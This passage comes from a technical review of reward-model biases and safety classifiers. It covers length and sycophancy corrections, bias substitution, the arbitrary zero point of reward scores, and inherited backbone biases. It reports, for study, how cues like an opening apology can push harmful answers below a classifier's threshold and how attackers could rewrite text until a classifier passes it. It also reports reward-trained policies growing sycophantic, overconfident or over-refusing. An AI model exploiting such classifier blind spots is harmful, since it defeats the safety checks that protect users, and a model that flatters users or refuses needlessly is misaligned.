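Projection did not fix sycophancy. On the mixed reasoning tasks, it cut the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut helpful agreement, where the user was right and the reward model by itself was wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In mathematics, it raised the AllenAI model's agreement with mistaken users from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut its helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%.

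The direction in this case represents agreement itself. Agreement is good only when the user is right, but the projection treats both cases alike. The researchers checked this by training a linear classifier on the hidden states. It separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly in four of the five reward models, but it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, at separating agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one.

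The researchers also class model style as resistant, but their evidence is weaker. The linear classifier detected style moderately well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction lowered the scores to 0.53–0.62, a drop to near chance similar to the one for length. It is still unclear whether projection would remove the style bias from the rewards themselves.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

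A correction can work on the bias it targets and still make something else worse. *Reward Bias Substitution*, whose authors include three of the researchers behind the projection method, shows this in policy training. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each setting.

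The penalty shortened the answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170 at the highest setting. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, even as the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. The score for this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

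Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The likely reason is that dropping hedges saves tokens, which reduces the penalty, and also raises the score from the reward model, which lost 27 points of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, though, and brevity may have hurt accuracy in other ways.

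The mathematics of correlated cues shows how this can happen even if the correction leaves the reward for confidence untouched. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and confidence, with weights w_L and w_C, and that both vary normally among the starting policy's answers. With the usual penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting policy, ideal training shifts the average confidence by

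[w_C · Var(C) + w_L · Cov(L, C)] / λ

where Var(C) is the variance of confidence and Cov(L, C) is its covariance with length. The second term is there because a policy that moves towards longer answers also picks up whatever usually accompanies them.

Suppose both variances and λ are 1, and the covariance is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. If both weights are 1, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes length from the reward by setting w_L to 0, confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, although its own weight is unchanged, because the reward for length had been reducing the increase. If the developer instead penalises length with a weight of −1, confidence rises by 1.5.

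Sycophancy may be linked to length in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour these answers, but the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in the training experiment.

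### A correction that passed its own test

Corrections can also fail on the cue they target. One published method fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a large pool of answers, then subtracts the curve from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tests this method on the five reward models from the earlier study. When all prompts were pooled, the method appeared to work, reducing the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

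The researchers then used the corrected rewards for best-of-N selection, keeping the highest-scoring of N = 64 answers to each prompt. This time the relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, and it grew in size for three of the four newer reward models:

| Reward model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 |
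| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 |

These figures come from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. On mathematics problems, the correlation grew for all four, this time in favour of longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the selected answers were significantly worse for only two reward models after adjusting for length. For one of them, the AllenAI model, accuracy in mathematics also fell by 3.6 points.

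Pooling hides the problem because some prompts call for longer answers than others. For example, one prompt might have answers of 100 and 120 words, both with a reward of 1, and another might have answers of 300 and 320 words, both with a reward of 3. Length doesn't affect the reward within either prompt, but across all four answers the reward rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that slope lowers the longer answer in each pair by about 0.2 points relative to the shorter one, so the correction creates a bias toward shorter answers where there was none.

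Null-space projection did better in the same setting. *One Bias After Another* reports that the method reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. Average best-of-N accuracy in mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, the AllenAI model again selected worse answers after the correction.

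### Correcting several biases at once

If corrections fail because cues are correlated, it makes sense to correct for several cues together. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this in *BIASREDUCER* for seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They train a small network to represent each feature in the reward model's hidden states, using natural differences between answers and, for most features, rewrites that add or remove the feature. They then find the direction in which the hidden state varies with each feature and reduce the reward head's dependence on that direction.

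This is close to null-space projection. With a linear reward head, removing a direction from the head gives the same scores as removing it from every hidden state. In the two-dimensional example, the head (2, 1) would become (0.8, −0.6), and the rewards for A and B would again be 3 and 2. The method mainly adds a way to choose the edits. It sets a strength for each feature, allowing at most a two-point loss of accuracy on held-out preference data. For each new dataset, it selects up to four features by how strongly they affect the rewards there, without using labels for which answers people preferred.

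Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose on all three benchmarks:

- from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style
- from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, which contains only pairs where people chose the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting
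- from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial cues

Further training on extra preference pairs was the stronger of the two retraining methods tested, raising scores by between 4 and 5 points on each benchmark. On the safety questions in RM-Bench, which are the most relevant to classifiers, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. This suggests that style causes some of reward models' errors on safety comparisons.

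In the first two benchmarks, the plainer answer is always the right one, so a reward model that had merely switched to preferring plain answers would score very well. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show how large this effect can be. They applied the curve-fitting correction for length to a reward model called FsfairX. Its accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but on the easy part, where the better answer has the fancier style, it fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. The two-point limit in BiasReducer offers some protection against this, but results on the easy part would be more convincing.

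Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies with one of their edited reward models and compared them with policies trained on the original rewards. Another language model judged 100 answers from each policy. Sycophantic answers fell from 8% to 4% for one policy and from 11% to 3% for the other, and needlessly wordy answers fell from 74% to 58% and from 70% to 55%. Quality improved slightly for the first policy and stayed level for the second. These results are encouraging, but the drops in sycophancy amount to only four and eight answers.

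Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the network. For each of five cues (length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text), they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with the cue. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median over 500 examples, so that these neurons no longer contribute to differences in score between answers. They call this a causal intervention because it estimates what the reward would be if the answers did not differ in these cues. Most of the neurons are in the early layers, which suggests that the network detects such cues before it has processed much of the meaning.

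Researchers edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks hardly changed. On RM-Bench, GRM went from 68.0% to 68.6% and FsfairX from 71.3% to 71.2%. The effect was larger when the researchers used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained two policies on the labels. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model rose by between 0.4 and 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and policy. For one policy, editing GRM raised the win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%, above the 40.6% it reached with labels from a reward model of 70 billion parameters.

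Reduced bias can't fully explain these gains. Policies trained on FsfairX's labels improved even though the longer answer was preferred in 63.4% of the labelled pairs after the intervention, up from 63.2% before it, and the shares for bold text and exclamation marks also rose slightly. With GRM, by contrast, the intervention reduced four of the five biases in the labels.

The same experiments appear to show another case of substitution. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected GRM for length alone, with either a fixed penalty or the fitted curve, one policy's answers became shorter, but their average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to more than 0.60. When they intervened on all five cues, the average was 0.49.

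### How far a clean test can be trusted

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that moves the bias to another cue or overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four starting policies that share the same test data, rewards and correction. After training, one policy has improved without a new bias, another has improved but gained a new bias, and the other two have become worse, one of them with a new bias.

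In the example with length and confidence, the effect of removing the reward for length depends on the starting policy. The correction doubled the rise in confidence, from 0.5 to 1, when the covariance was −0.5, but would reduce it from 1.5 to 1 if the covariance were +0.5. A fixed test set can't be used to predict whether the correction will increase or reduce the rise, because the covariance is a property of the policy that someone will later train.

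The paper also proves that a different test is sufficient. The developer trains one policy on the original rewards and another on the corrected ones, then compares their answers for true quality and every other cue of concern. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different starting policies. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to certify a clean success. The more recent BiasReducer comes closer because it reports quality, length, wordiness and sycophancy after training, but it does not report confidence, the cue to which the bias shifted in the length-penalty experiment. Even a complete test covers only the cues on its list, and an automated search may find others.

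A clean result on a length test shows that length no longer affects the score much on texts like those tested. This may be most of what a developer needs from a safety classifier that screens ordinary conversations, provided the test texts resemble the real ones. The result offers less assurance if the classifier's score also helps to train a policy, or if attackers can keep rewriting a text until it passes, because both processes select for whatever cues the classifier still rewards, as best-of-N selection does.

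## From a reward score to a safe or unsafe verdict

The most direct way to build a safety classifier from preference training is to label an answer unsafe when its reward-model score falls below some threshold. This needs no further training, but it works only if a given score means roughly the same thing for every prompt, which training on comparisons alone does not guarantee.

### Why a reward score has no zero

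The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a number f(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, choosing a different number for each prompt. The gap for any pair becomes

[r(x, y_w) + f(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + f(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The added number cancels, so the loss stays the same, and no amount of comparison data can determine f. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point for a single constant added to every score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, makes it more generally. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

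Suppose a reward model gives a good cake recipe a score of 1 and a poor one −1. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's house, it scores a refusal at 3 and working instructions at 1. A threshold of 0 rejects the poor recipe and passes the burglary instructions. If we subtract 4 from both scores for the burglary question, the refusal gets −1 and the instructions −3, and the same threshold rejects both. Both sets of scores fit the preference data equally well.

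Policy training doesn't reveal the problem either. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Some training methods subtract each prompt's average score anyway. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) does this with scores from a prompted language model to decide which answers to reinforce, but it also uses the average to decide how strongly those scores should influence training. A reward model can therefore train excellent policies even if applying a threshold to its scores is useless.

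Every trained reward model has some offset for each prompt, which depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises. The resulting scores may still be quite usable. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its reward models' scores agreed well with annotators' ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale, even though the models were trained on pairs of answers.

But some common techniques set an offset that is wrong for safety. Developers have often normalised rewards to average zero for every prompt. Dai and colleagues trained their later reward models with a penalty on large scores, which also pushes the average towards zero, because the sum of squared scores for a prompt is smallest when they average zero. If every sampled answer to a prompt is harmful, centring the scores on zero gives some harmful answers scores above zero.

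*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer before using a reward score r for safety decisions. A simple one estimates the probability that an answer is safe as σ(a·r + b), with a and b fitted to labelled examples. This finds the best single threshold for the mix of prompts in those examples, but it can't correct offsets that vary between prompts, because it applies the same a and b to all prompts.

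### Fixing the zero with safety labels

The Safe RLHF cost model solves this problem during training, because its loss for each pair adds two label terms to the usual comparison:

loss = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

C is the cost, y_w is the more harmful answer and s is the safety label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The label terms can be read as comparisons with an imaginary answer of cost 0, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The probability that a harmful answer is ranked as more harmful than this borderline answer is σ(C − 0), which gives the label term. The labels thus give all prompts the same fixed reference point.

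Suppose a prompt has a harmless answer with cost −1 and a harmful one with cost +1. The two label terms add up to about 0.63. If we add 3 to both costs, the comparison term doesn't change, but the harmless answer now has a cost of +2 and the label terms rise to about 2.15, so training will undo the shift.

Dai and colleagues trained three cost models in successive rounds, each on answers from the latest policy. On test data, the first ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and classified 95.6% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The next two ranked 76.1% and 74.2% of pairs correctly, but classified only 84.5% and 85.9% of answers correctly. A single model trained on data from all three rounds had a ranking accuracy of 70.4% and a classification accuracy of 85.8%. The later test sets were probably harder, since the policy had become safer and the researchers had begun to add prompts designed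 to provoke it. Ranking accuracy has limited room to rise because the crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 66.5% of the safety comparisons.

*Llama 2* gives the clearest evidence that safety labels provide information that comparisons don't. Most comparisons in Meta's safety data were between two safe answers (47%) or two unsafe ones (35%), and only 18% were between a safe answer and an unsafe one. When Meta added a loss based on safety labels to its safety reward model, ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that scored below the midpoint rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta's comparison doesn't include the share of safe answers that scored below the midpoint, so part of the gain may come from lower scores for all answers.

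Even with a meaningful zero, a developer may want a different cut-off. When training a policy, Dai and colleagues limited its average cost, first to 0 and in later rounds to −3. An average of 0 would allow many harmful answers if enough others were very safe. For single answers, zero has remained the convention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), for example, counts an answer as harmful if its cost is above 0.

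### Can the comparisons move the zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons in this loss can overwhelm the labels. If two answers are both safe but one is slightly worse, and the better one's cost is fixed at −0.9, the comparison pushes the worse answer's cost up while its label pulls that cost below zero. K answers to a prompt have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs. With five answers, comparisons outnumber labels two to one, and they calculate that the loss is then lowest when the worse answer's cost is about +0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

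This calculation counts each label once, but the published loss includes two label terms for every pair, one for each answer. An answer that appears in four comparisons therefore has its label counted four times. With this weighting, the best cost for the worse answer is −0.45, which is still safe. The same holds for any number of answers, provided that the rankings agree with the labels and the cost model can give each answer whatever score fits best. At a cost of zero, the label pulls the worst safe answer down at least as strongly as the comparisons with other safe answers push it up. A real network can't set each score independently, because changing its weights for one answer affects its scores for others, so the comparisons could still cause some errors. But the original loss doesn't have the imbalance that Pandit and colleagues describe.

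Pandit and colleagues' measurements are harder to dismiss. They collected 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy and had human experts judge them. The original cost model rated only 94 answers safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of those. A replacement that the researchers had trained on safety labels alone rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The original model must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 628 answers. On XSTest, an independent set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, the original model scored 0.07 and the replacement 0.91.

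Pandit and colleagues blame keywords for the cost model's mistakes. In one of their examples, the original cost model flagged a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. If warning words in a refusal do raise the cost, this bias works in the opposite direction to the apology bias in safety judges.

But a cost model that flags nine answers in ten may have its zero in the wrong place for those answers. The counts come from a single threshold, so they can't distinguish a misplaced zero from a failure to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They are also hard to reconcile with the original evaluation, in which crowdworkers judged only 2.45% of the final policy's answers harmful and the cost model scored most of the policy's answers below zero. The two evaluations used different prompts, and Pandit and colleagues deliberately included many attempts to trick the policy.

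### A reward model that reads the safety policy

A fixed cut-off of zero also depends on a fixed definition of harm. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes CSRM, a reward model whose cut-off depends on a written policy. CSRM starts from a Llama 3.1 8B chat model and takes the policy, the conversation and the answer as input. It predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe", and its reward is the log-odds of "safe". The reward is zero when the two words are equally likely, and training on safety labels ties this zero point to the policy.

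Like Dai and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues combine labels with comparisons. But many of their comparisons involve one answer under two policies, one strict and one lenient, and they train the model to treat the answer as safer under the lenient policy. To create the policies, a language model listed the kinds of violation within a category, such as severed body parts within violence, and sorted them by severity. It then wrote lenient rules that banned only the worst few kinds and strict rules that banned more of them. The researchers kept a pair of rules only if a statistical test showed that the stricter rule caught at least 95% of what the lenient one caught. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, they agreed with the intended order in 85 of them.

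For the label training, a language model also invented categories that would make a particular answer unsafe or explicitly allow it. The researchers added these categories to the policy or left them out, which changed the correct label without changing the answer.

The table compares CSRM with three guard models and two general language models used as judges. Each cell gives the F1 score, followed by the calibration error in brackets, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The calibration error is a smoothed version of expected calibration error that needs no bins.

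| Classifier | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 83.9 (11.9) | 95.0 (5.1) | 84.0 (16.9) | 13.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 80.3 (9.2) | 95.1 (4.2) | 86.9 (15.6) | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 87.3 (14.1) | 95.3 (7.6) | 85.9 (17.7) | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 93.1 (11.0) | 93.5 (11.0) | 82.2 (21.0) | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 76.2 (14.4) | 91.2 (11.0) | 81.4 (16.9) | 73.4 |
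| CSRM | 91.1 (1.7) | 95.3 (4.7) | 94.6 (7.6) | 75.8 |

CSRM trained on other examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, so the last two columns, CoSApien and DynaBench, are a fairer test because they contain policies it had not seen. CSRM has the best F1 score on both, but CoSApien has only 200 items, and the lead over the untouched chat model on DynaBench is small. On WildGuardMix, CSRM ties for the best F1 score but has the lowest score of any system tested for ranking answers across all thresholds. Both results are possible because a well-placed cut-off can make up for a slightly worse ranking.

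Without the two kinds of generated policies, the calibration error on BeaverTails was 5.6, well below that of the guard models, so most of the improvement on that dataset came from other parts of the training, probably its labelled examples. On CoSApien, the strict and lenient pairs lowered the error from 14.1 to 12.3 without improving the F1 score. Adding the invented categories then lowered the error to 7.6 and raised the F1 score by 13 points.

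Guard models have roughly the opposite weakness to ordinary reward models. Their labels give them a cut-off, but they are poor at judging which of two answers is less safe. On comparisons from Safe RLHF, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma picked the safer answer 59% of the time, while CSRM picked it 76% of the time. But CSRM had trained on comparisons from the same dataset, which the guard models may not have seen.

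CSRM's zero depends only partly on the policy it reads. Jiang and colleagues took answers that broke one rule and changed only that rule. CSRM flagged 84% of the answers with the strict rule in place, about 72% with the rule deleted, and about 14% when the policy explicitly allowed the content. It evidently still applies a general standard of harm learned in training. Many users may want this, but a company that deletes a rule to stop the flags will still get most of them.

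### Two thresholds and how their authors chose them

While training the Llama 2 chat models, Meta used the logistic function to convert its safety reward model's raw scores to numbers between 0 and 1, and treated answers scoring below 0.15 as unsafe. On Meta's own safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe (precision), and 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it (recall).

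This would be a poor result for a filter in front of users, but Meta used the threshold to switch between two rewards. If an answer's safety score was below 0.15, or if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, the policy received the safety score as its reward. Otherwise it received the score from a separate helpfulness reward model. The tags gave some protection against unsafe answers that the threshold missed. A false alarm would give a harmless answer a low reward and could teach the policy to refuse too much, which is a plausible reason to prefer high precision. *Llama 2* reports the precision and recall but doesn't explain why Meta chose this balance.

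In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) counted an answer as harmful if a DeBERTa-based reward model from OpenAssistant scored it below −3. Pant applied this threshold to answers from four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one trained on example answers, one trained directly on preference pairs, and one trained on both. Each version answered 50 prompts that contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". For 50 ordinary prompts, Pant counted an answer as helpful if the same reward model scored it above −2.

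Pant chose both thresholds by reading sample answers alongside their scores. Harmful answers consistently scored below −4, and harmless or neutral ones mostly scored between −2 and +1. This is a reasonable start, but Pant reports no precision or recall against human labels, so the error rates at −3 are unknown.

The reward model had learned general preferences from comparisons, which left the zero point of its scores arbitrary. A confused but harmless answer could score below −3, and a model as small as OPT-350M probably writes many such answers. *Llama 2* includes a test of an OpenAssistant reward model from the same DeBERTa family. That model scored the preferred answer higher in 68.4% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the kind of data that Pant used, but in only 53.4% of Meta's safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

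The threshold matters a lot here because many scores were close to it. The original model's average score on the violent prompts was −3.60, so a modest offset for such prompts could have changed many verdicts. The share of harmless answers ranged from 36% for the version trained only on preference pairs to 48% for the one trained only on example answers. The difference is six answers out of 50, too few to rank the four versions reliably even with a perfect threshold.

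### What a biased score does at the threshold

Labels can set the score's zero point without removing bias from the score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons don't determine the offset between prompts, but they do determine the differences between answers to the same prompt, including any bonus for a cue such as a familiar format. How much this bias affects a classifier depends on how many answers score close to the threshold.

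Suppose a classifier gives each answer a harm score and flags answers that score above 0. The scores of harmful answers are normally distributed with mean +1.28 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmless answers with mean −1.28 and the same standard deviation. About 10% of harmful answers then score below 0 and get through, and about 10% of harmless answers score above 0 and are wrongly flagged.

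Now suppose that a cue, such as an opening apology, lowers every score by 0.5. The average for harmful answers falls to 0.78, and the classifier misses the roughly 22% that score below the threshold. The average for harmless answers falls to −1.78, and false alarms drop to about 4%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the average error rate rises only slightly, from 10% to about 13%, even though the classifier misses more than twice as many harmful answers as before.

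A measure that uses only the ranking of scores, not the threshold, can hide the bias completely. If every test answer contains the apology, all the scores fall by the same amount and their order doesn't change. The bias affects the ranking only when some test answers contain the apology and others don't.

Moving the threshold to −0.5 would bring both error rates back to 10% for answers with the apology. For answers without it, false alarms would rise to about 22% and misses would fall to about 4%. Sending scores near the threshold to a second judge would catch some of the new misses, but the shift also moves some harmful answers from that uncertain range into the one that looks clearly safe.

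The average is even more misleading when few answers in real traffic are harmful. If only one answer in 100 is harmful, the cue cuts the overall error rate from 10% to about 4% by removing most of the false alarms, which make up nearly all the errors. The developer would see this improvement even though the share of harmful answers that get through more than doubles.

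## What a classifier inherits from its backbone

Guard models don't threshold a reward score, so a bias from a preference-trained backbone affects them only if it persists through fine-tuning. This depends largely on whether the fine-tuning labels contain any evidence about the cue that triggers the bias.

### Why a guard can easily pick up an existing feature

A trained language model already represents many properties of a text, and fine-tuning tends to reuse them. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021) tested whether two measurements can predict which properties a new classifier will rely on. The first is how easily a feature can be extracted from the model's representations. They trained a classifier to detect the feature and computed how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who has only those representations.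 A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits. The second is the share of training examples that show a misleading cue to be unreliable because the cue appears without the property that determines the label.

In their simplest experiment, small networks learned from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers, with the number 2 as the misleading cue. When the correct rule was that the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the networks made no errors once 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. Another rule, that the first and last numbers match, took about a thousand times as many bits to extract as the cue. The networks failed to learn this rule properly even when a large share of the data were counterexamples. Extractability also helped predict which features language models such as BERT and GPT-2 relied on after fine-tuning on artificial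 English sentences.

Harm is often hard to extract because it depends on what the text would enable someone to do. Stock phrases and length are much easier to extract. In the projection tests, a linear classifier detected length almost perfectly in most of the reward models. Preference training that rewards a cue may make it even easier to extract, and a guard would then need more counterexamples to learn to ignore it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team supplied counterexamples by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger.

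In this account, the backbone makes a cue easy to use, and the labels determine whether the cue counts for or against a text. But a backbone can also pass on the direction of a bias. *LEVI* (2024) illustrates this with a linear model, using a result from Xue and colleagues. Suppose the harm score is a weighted sum of features, and x₁ is 1 if the text contains an apology and 0 otherwise. With the logistic loss, each training example changes the apology's weight w₁ in proportion to

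(σ(score) − label) · x₁

If no training example contains an apology, x₁ is always 0, so training never changes w₁. If the backbone starts with w₁ = −0.8, the weight stays at −0.8. A harmful text that scores +0.5 without an apology then scores −0.3 with one, and the classifier labels it safe.

In real networks, changing a weight for one kind of text also affects others. Some developers also replace the output layer, which removes any direct link between a cue and the old output. Generative guards such as Llama Guard generate their verdicts as words, so they can keep the backbone's output layer and its existing associations with "safe" and "unsafe".

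Fine-tuning may also hide an old behaviour without erasing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning often adds a small "wrapper" around an existing capability. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons partly restored performance on the original task and reduced it on the new one.

### Reward models that prefer "Love" or "Freedom"

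The most direct evidence that a scoring model inherits biases from its backbone comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026). They studied ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asking for the worst. Each model scored single words as answers.

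The researchers then ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

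These preferences are relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the highest-scoring words for both types of model. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. A real difference in values should reverse when the question asks for the worst thing, but only the difference for care clearly did. Those for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which may mean that the reward models favour certain words whatever the question.

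Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities the backbones assigned to these words. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, so it can't have originated in preference training.

They also compared the two backbones over their whole shared vocabulary. Given the exponential link between reward and probability in policy training, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one model into the other. The raw ratio is misleading for words that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

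score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the probability under Gemma and q is the probability under Llama. A word with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 scores about 1. A word with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a larger ratio of q to p, but its score is close to zero. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

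### Holding the preference data fixed

Public reward models differ in their data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing.

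The researchers then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained at 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method is designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the backbone's biases too.

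This is good evidence that a backbone can influence scores after identical preference training. But the researchers tracked the training runs with a single prompt and one-word answers, and they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the bias. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain little information about whether freedom is better than love, so this bias may be unusually likely to survive training. The inherited bias came from pretraining, and the models that inherited it were reward models, so the study doesn't show that a safety classifier inherits a bias toward apologies or length from preference training.

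### Earlier evidence for the role of fine-tuning data

Earlier work on social stereotypes had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that biases a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this hypothesis on RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019. They fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. For the toxicity task, which is close to safety classification, they measured bias as the classifier's tendency to raise more false alarms on comments that mention certain groups, for example with the word "gay".

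Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the backbone by adding random noise to its word representations, applying a debiasing method, or replacing all its weights with random ones. The biases of the finished classifiers changed little. Even without any pretraining, the classifier's pattern of bias across groups in the toxicity task had a correlation of 0.64 with the normal classifier's. For occupations, the correlation was 0.93.

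The fine-tuning data explained more than the backbone did. In a regression on the toxicity results, a 10% increase in the share of a group's mentions in that data that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise in the false-alarm rate. A one-standard-deviation increase in the backbone's negative sentiment towards the group was associated with a 3.7% rise.

But the backbone mattered a great deal when Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned a group from the fine-tuning data. The original pattern of bias disappeared in the classifier without pretraining but stayed almost the same in the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. The pretrained classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and they suspect that it had learned hostile uses of such words from the web. This fits the linear example, where fine-tuning does not correct what the backbone has learned about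 a cue if the fine-tuning data contain no evidence about it.

Changes to a model's bias during an intermediate stage of training may also carry over to the classifier. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a backbone with an objective that reduces bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it again without that objective. According to Steed and colleagues' summary, the first step helped to reduce bias in later tasks, including hate-speech and toxicity detection. Preference training is also an intermediate stage, so it might introduce a bias that carries over in the same way.

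### Tests on newer language models

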